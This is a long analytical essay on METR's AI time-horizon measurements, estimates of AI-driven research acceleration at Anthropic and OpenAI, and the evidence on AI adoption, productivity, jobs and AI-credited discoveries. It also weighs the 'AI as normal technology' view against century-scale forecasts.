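Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates a time for tasks that nobody has been properly timed on.
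3. An AI system tries each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, imply an h of 12 hours and a k of about 0.6. A 40-hour task then has odds of about 0.49 to 1, or a 33% chance of success.

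A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### From four minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table lists five of these models, followed by two later ones. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

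| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
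| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures are slightly too high.

The estimate of how fast the horizon doubles depends on the starting year. METR found a doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

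METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It fits a curve to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which works only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. By early 2026, the best models failed few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to that account, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

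### Why 80% matters more than 50% at work

An employer would rarely hand over a job to a system that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the model's 50% horizon. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours.

Reliability matters most when work has several steps. If a project has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody checks the results along the way, the project succeeds 33% of the time. At 50% per step, it succeeds 3% of the time.

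Giving an AI system more attempts at a task helps less than it would if its failures were random. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, three attempts at every task would raise its overall success rate only from 50% to about 63%. If it had an even chance on every task, three attempts would raise the rate to about 88%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy for a program with an automatic test but hard for a business plan.

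METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Many jobs need at least 99% reliability.

### How far to trust the trend

One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models' horizon rose from about one hour to about four in 2025, a range covered by only 14 tasks in the original set. A company whose training happened to suit those 14 tasks could have looked far ahead of its rivals.

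In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. Accounting for people who failed a task raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. If horizons double every four months, even a 2.3-fold error shifts the date on which models reach a given horizon by only about five months.

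The estimated doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

The statistician William Fithian found a different problem with the scale, which assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it equally harder for an AI. Fithian dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 started at the bottom of this flat range, so part of the rise between 2023 and early 2025 required relatively little improvement in ability. Later gains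 were harder because they were above that range, where the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6.

### What happens when a test runs out

Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems solve nearly every problem in it, so that it can no longer distinguish between them. They usually respond by writing a harder test, as METR did in November.

Epoch tries to maintain a single scale across these changes with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines the results of many tests, using the overlaps between them to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. This allows a model tested only on new, hard tests to be compared with one tested only on old, easy ones. Epoch has estimated that the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling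 of the 80% horizon, which implies a doubling about every four months, close to METR's figure. The two measures don't independently confirm each other, since both rely heavily on problems with answers a computer can check.

A high score shows that a system can solve problems like those in the test, but it does not show general intelligence, and neither does skill at chess or Go. Superintelligence covers nearly all intellectual work, and programming and mathematics problems test only a small part of it.

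The most extreme example now comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had earlier called it a "claimed" proof. The original proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Even after a computer checks the proof, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

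If the proof holds, an AI has helped do something that the best humans could not do in more than 160 years. That is strong evidence that machines can surpass people at important intellectual work, and much stronger evidence than a high score on problems with known answers. But a proof is the easiest kind of discovery to check, so it is weak evidence of how well AI can do work whose quality computers can't check.

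### Tasks without an answer key

METR's tasks leave out most of what makes ordinary jobs difficult. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations, other people and goals that nobody has fully stated. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests were used.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons also grew exponentially in fields other than software, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a one-week horizon in programming could have a horizon of a few minutes on another kind of task.

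The November results cover tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for succeeding at a task, which works well when a computer can check thousands of attempts. The method is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

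These failures fit an objection that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made for decades: neural networks do well on problems like those they were trained on and become unreliable on others. On his view, rising scores may mean only that developers have trained models on more kinds of problem. The best reply is that the range of problems models handle well keeps growing and now includes some that nobody had solved. Some of METR's tasks are also private, so models can't simply have memorised the answers. Marcus's objection still has force for tasks where developers have no easy way to reward success, and will continue to unless skill at checkable tasks carries over to them.

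Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, thinks language models have a more basic flaw. They write one word at a time, and each word has some chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1% and no mistake can be undone, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 10,000-word answer has almost none. He concludes that human-level AI will have to build a model of the world and use it to plan.

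METR's data count against that calculation, because models fail less often on long tasks and more often on short ones than LeCun's argument implies. If irreversible mistakes caused the failures at a constant rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 10% of 40-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 33% and about 82%. Modern systems run their programs, read the error messages and fix their mistakes, so the mistakes don't simply add up. More of their failures seem to come from particular tasks that they can't do at all, which is closer to Marcus's complaint. This doesn't refute LeCun's view that some other design would be better.

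### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Companies that use AI in their own research can measure how well it does on real work rather than on designed tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, gives estimated success rates for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

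Naam looks instead at the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time. He gets 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from test scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR's testers were new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three to four, which a trend that doubles every four months would close in less than a year.

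Naam's more important claim is that performance on real work is also improving much more slowly than the forecasts predict. Whether that is true depends on which success rate we use. If we fit a curve of METR's type to OpenAI's four percentages, taking the middle of each range of task lengths, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every five months, only a little slower than the trend on METR's tests. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. This is a rough estimate, and the 80% figures extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-hour ones it is based on. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, the estimate suggests that people can disagree about the same data because OpenAI's agents got much better at occasionally finishing long tasks without getting much more reliable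 on short ones.

The agents' average success rates also varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers still find the agents valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

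### How much AI research does AI do?

Good and his successors expected machines to take over the design of better machines. AI companies now publish figures on how far this has gone, but each company uses its own definition and measures its own progress.

Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into its software in May 2026, though these may be the least important lines. Anthropic also rates how much of the work Claude does on each piece of AI research. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work and Anthropic's own models did the rating. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the writer Benjamin Todd extended this trend and got near-complete automation by the end of 2027. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in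 which AI develops its own successors.

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction, while people still choose what to work on. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI describing it as its first publicly available model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI aims to have an AI that can advance research on its own by March 2028.

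Research may not speed up as much as code output does, because the rest of the work still limits the pace. If researchers spend half their time coding, even instant coding can only double their speed. If a company's code output rises much more than that, some of the extra code must be less useful, for example because people test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Readers raised this point in a discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, who had tried to estimate Anthropic's research speed from its code output. Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

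### METR's attempt to measure the speed-up

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, the only close look outsiders have had. They estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which led Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward. As far as the public can see, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

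Other ways of doing the analysis give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than those of its rivals. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Either would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

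It is also hard to say how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing didn't cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for 80% of it. If so, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7 if the total speed-up was 1.9 times, or by about 1.3 if it was 1.4 times. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about 2026, for which the best evidence is secret.

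Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

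Anthropic's public account was more cautious. In August the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private, where its central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

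The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it matters because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

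ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of key evidence from METR's report. He accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on the company's cooperation for access.

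### A faster pace is not yet an explosion

To identify an intelligence explosion, we would need to see a company's speed-up keep growing without a matching rise in staff and computing power. If the company's tools doubled its pace once and the pace then held steady, that would not be an intelligence explosion.

The record is too short to show whether progress jumped once or keeps accelerating. METR's headline figure compares only two growth rates, one from a period before October 2025 and one from the year after it. Zvi concedes that the public models alone fit a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview, but argues that unreleased models rule this out. Only Anthropic and METR have tested those models, so nobody else can check his argument.

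METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that was likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but said that it was not confident in this result and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. While that remains so, the number of capable people and the quality of their decisions limit how far the feedback loop of AI improving AI can go. The failures on judgement tasks suggest that this limit could last longer than the coding results imply, though it could disappear quickly if models learn to choose good experiments.

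### What this means for "within a century"

A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours of work, or 2,000 working weeks. Extending the time horizon from a working week to a career takes 11 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a career-long horizon in early 2030. At METR's long-run rate of seven months, they would reach it in 2033. Even if each doubling took five years, they would reach it in the early 2080s, well before 2109.

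The measurements therefore support the century claim much better than they support a forecast for any particular year. A tenfold error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, or a doubling time that is wrong by half, would invalidate a forecast for 2027 but move the projected date by only a few years. The century claim fails only if progress nearly stops, or if it continues on the kinds of task that METR measures but not on other kinds. Progress could nearly stop because growth in spending on training can't continue at its recent rate. It is harder to assess whether progress will extend to other kinds of task, since researchers have only begun to test models on work that requires judgement.

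The horizon also compares models with hired professionals, not with the best people in each field. It can't measure how far a machine exceeds human ability, because METR needs a human completion time for every task, and nobody can provide one for a problem that no human has solved.

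## What AI has changed so far in work, science and daily life

In its popular form, the claim is that smarter-than-human machines will change every life. Success on timed tasks doesn't measure how much AI has changed people's lives so far, whether or not they use it. More than a billion people now use AI, so we can at least look at what has happened to them.

AI's effects so far test the claim only in part, because no smarter-than-human machine exists yet. Small effects could mean that today's systems are still too weak, and large effects wouldn't prove that superintelligence is on its way. But the effects can show how quickly people adopt a machine that does mental work, and how much a gain on one task improves the final result. Both are relevant to smarter machines, which would enter the same firms and face the same laws and habits, at least at first.

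### Use, dependence and transformation

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users a year later. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (ITHome, 2026) put the number at 1.2 billion by autumn 2026, about one person in seven. It has more than 100 million paying customers, including businesses' staff.

Few products have spread as fast as ChatGPT, which reached a billion weekly users in under four years. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The AFP report in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives six years for Facebook, which fits only if one counts from 2006, when it opened to the general public. ChatGPT had the advantage of arriving when billions of people already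 owned smartphones. Even so, it reached a billion seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026).

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that uses AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so part of the jump in the middle of this table comes from the change in wording.

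| Period | Question | Share of US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Old | 3.7% |
| June 2025 | Old | about 9% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | New | 18% |
| April to June 2026 | New | just over 21% |

The first figure comes from Employ America, a research group, and the last from a government working paper that TechInformed describes. That paper also shows that firms at first overestimated how fast AI use would grow. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

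The 18% figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses that figure, puts the share at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. AI use is more common among individuals than among firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025.

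All these figures measure use, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone who runs a business on it. Dependence goes further than use, and means people can't or won't go back to working without the tool. Transformation goes further still, and means people organise their work or lives differently, as they did when cars let them live far from their jobs.

The best evidence of dependence on AI comes from a late-2025 experiment in which METR asked software developers to do a random half of their tasks without AI, for $50 an hour. A growing share of developers refused to take part on those terms, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers could still program unaided,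 so they depended on AI by preference, and AI is unusually good at their kind of work.

### Trials with programmers

METR had run the experiment once before, between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

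That result became famous, but it applies to the tools of early 2025. In the later experiment, METR found that ten developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. The true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the experiment. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

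Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but rely on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because people also use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Respondents estimated that their gain in March 2025 had been 1.3 times, but METR's trial measured a slowdown in that period. This gap is a good reason to discount the survey answers, even though the trial studied a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

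### From code written to software used

Company records cover more people for longer than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The measure was how many pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the program.

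The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues also compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and then kept rising for months. Two stricter methods give only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate is not statistically significant, though both probably understate a gain that builds up with practice.

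The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. This company had bought unlimited AI tools and encouraged everyone to use them, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

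A pull request is still one step away from something a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each stage of the work for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier.

| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of before |
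|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Most of the gain is lost before it reaches the user. Demirer and colleagues attribute this loss to the human work at each later stage. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for that work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In the bottleneck formula that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the whole economy, this corresponds to a ρ of −3, below the −2 that they considered the lowest plausible value. Substitution may well be easier across an economy, where buyers can switch to other goods, but the estimate casts some doubt on their lower limit.

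The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. Developers have released many more new apps in the Apple and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in those stores or in two others that Demirer and colleagues checked. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find an audience. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

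In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, Demirer blames the missing gains on ways of working that firms designed before AI existed. He suggests smaller teams and more effort on the late stages. If he is right, the gains should appear as firms reorganise, so the present figures are a poor guide to the next twenty years.

### Young people looking for work

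Programming is also central to the argument over jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. There is no such gap among experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses.

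Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were mostly hiring fewer young people, while the number leaving changed little. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. One explanation is that language models learn from text, so they substitute for graduates' textbook knowledge more than for what people learn on the job.

According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires had already fallen by about five percentage points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, which weakens the argument that AI caused the decline. Remote work could also have contributed if firms are reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries, and argue that the jobs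 most exposed to AI are also the ones people can most easily do from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for remote work and interest rates, and kept widening long after rates had peaked. They also say that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had only returned to their relative position before the pandemic. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

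By contrast, unemployment figures do not suggest that AI has made it harder for new graduates to find work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

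Both findings could be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a hospital administrator lowers employment among young programmers without adding to unemployment. The survey Fairlie and Wu used is also far smaller than the payroll records, so it could miss a moderate effect.

Other comparisons give little support to the idea that AI is eliminating office jobs on a large scale. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of 21,000 American firms, in which the biggest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over two years. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because growing firms can afford both software and new staff. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025) reports that researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations had changed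 no faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than after the arrival of computers or the internet.

Some narrow groups have clearly lost work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one freelance website where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. I think AI has probably also reduced hiring of beginners in some exposed jobs, by less than the full 19%. Even that would only change how some people start their careers, which is far from transforming everyone's life.

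### Discoveries credited to AI

Scientific research that uses AI could affect people who never use a chatbot, through new drugs or cheaper goods. How much credit AI deserves for a discovery depends on who chose the problem, who checked the answer and how much was already known.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic scorer keeps the best versions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 procedure twice, needs 49. Mathematicians can check the new formula independently by multiplying it out. People chose the problem and wrote the scorer. Saving one multiplication in 49 has little practical effect by itself.

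Claims about the Erdős problems, a large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, show why such checking matters. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Problem 728 provided a better case in January 2026. GPT-5.2 found an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a proof that a computer could check. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own, though people first had to work out what Erdős had meant to ask. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis credited to Claude and Levent Alpoge would be a far greater achievement if it holds.

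Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that protein. Chemists still had to make the drug, and doctors had to test it on patients. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial assigned patients to groups at random, which makes it better evidence than a company's announcement. But Insilico sponsored the trial, which had only 71 patients in four groups, and a larger trial could fail.

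The mathematical results are the best confirmed and the furthest from ordinary life. The drug might one day matter a great deal to people with a deadly disease, but it must go through the same slow trials as any other drug.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think we should expect delays of this kind. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and remain in control of it, not that it will be unimportant, since electricity changed almost everything. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might soon surpass us.

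Their argument depends on separating three processes that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as a better language model. Companies then build applications, which are products that use the method reliably enough for a particular job. The applications then spread, or diffuse, as people learn to use them and organisations adapt to them. In the case He and colleagues studied, a new Claude model is a method and Claude Code, the programming tool built on it, is an application. The ten months of practice and the change in who reviewed code were diffusion. We can infer little about the speed of applications or diffusion from fast progress in methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes can kill people.

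Narayanan and Kapoor take their main comparison from the history of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little for manufacturing productivity for about forty years. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in buildings designed for the purpose, with workers trained for the new system. Computers followed a similar course. As He and colleagues note, the large investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed how they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

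ChatGPT grew to over a billion users in less than four years, and Demirer and colleagues call the speed of diffusion a distinguishing feature of generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such counts ignore how much people use a tool. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has become much heavier since then, at least among programmers. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

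### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI might speed up its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, teaching staff to use it and taking over the checks that slow everything down. Electric motors couldn't do this, so if AI does, the forty years that factories needed to reorganize around motors would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

The company that set out to double its output provides some evidence for this. AI had created a bottleneck in code review there, then eased it by taking over much of the reviewing. But AI raised output by only about 12% in older code projects, compared with about 44% in those started since 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Old systems seem to hold back AI much as old buildings held back the electric motor. Existing firms could get round this by building new systems, and new firms have no old ones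 to replace.

A machine that could do a whole job would remove more of the delay. An employer could give it a remote employee's work, with the same instructions and deadlines, without reorganising the office around a tool that does one task in ten. Evidence from weak systems is least useful here, because their users spend so much effort fitting them into work the systems can't finish. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that laws, liability and the need for trust apply to brilliant workers too, since even a gifted surgeon needs a licence and a new drug needs a trial, whoever designed it.

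It is unclear how these effects will balance. The share of American firms using AI rose by only about three percentage points in the first half of 2026, even though the models improved quickly, so there is no sign yet that the average firm is keeping pace with the technology. But most firms using AI had hardly begun to use systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves.

Slow diffusion is a strong objection to forecasts such as *AI 2027*, in which the world changes within a year or two of a breakthrough, but a much weaker one to a claim about a century. If the gains from AI took as long to arrive as those from electricity in factories, counting from the release of ChatGPT, they would arrive in about 2062. If they took twice as long, they would arrive in 2102, still before GOOD's deadline of 2109. Narayanan and Kapoor reject part of the century claim because they doubt that machines will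 surpass people in the way it describes. But even if they are entirely right about slow adoption, daily life could still be unrecognisable by 2109.

The words "every life" set a higher standard, which even electricity has not met. Several hundred million people still have no electricity at home, more than 140 years after Edison opened his power station.

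## The case made to general readers for paying attention

Few people will ever check a growth model or a measurement of AI agents, so writers who want the public to care about smarter-than-human machines need a shorter argument. Yudkowsky gave one in his 2007 talk, which took about six minutes. It has four premises:

- The stakes are the whole human future, because better minds would produce better technology and still better minds.
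- The outcome depends on which minds people build.
- Almost nobody was paying serious attention.
- Extra effort could therefore make a huge difference.

He called this "probably the single most important issue in the world" and asked his listeners to get in touch.

The argument fails without its second premise, because if all superintelligent machines behaved alike, people could only wait and see what happened. Yudkowsky replied that human beings share one brain design and so occupy a small dot in the space of possible minds, while "AI" covers everything outside the dot. Asking what an AI will do is then a bit like asking what a chemical will do, since the answer depends on which one.

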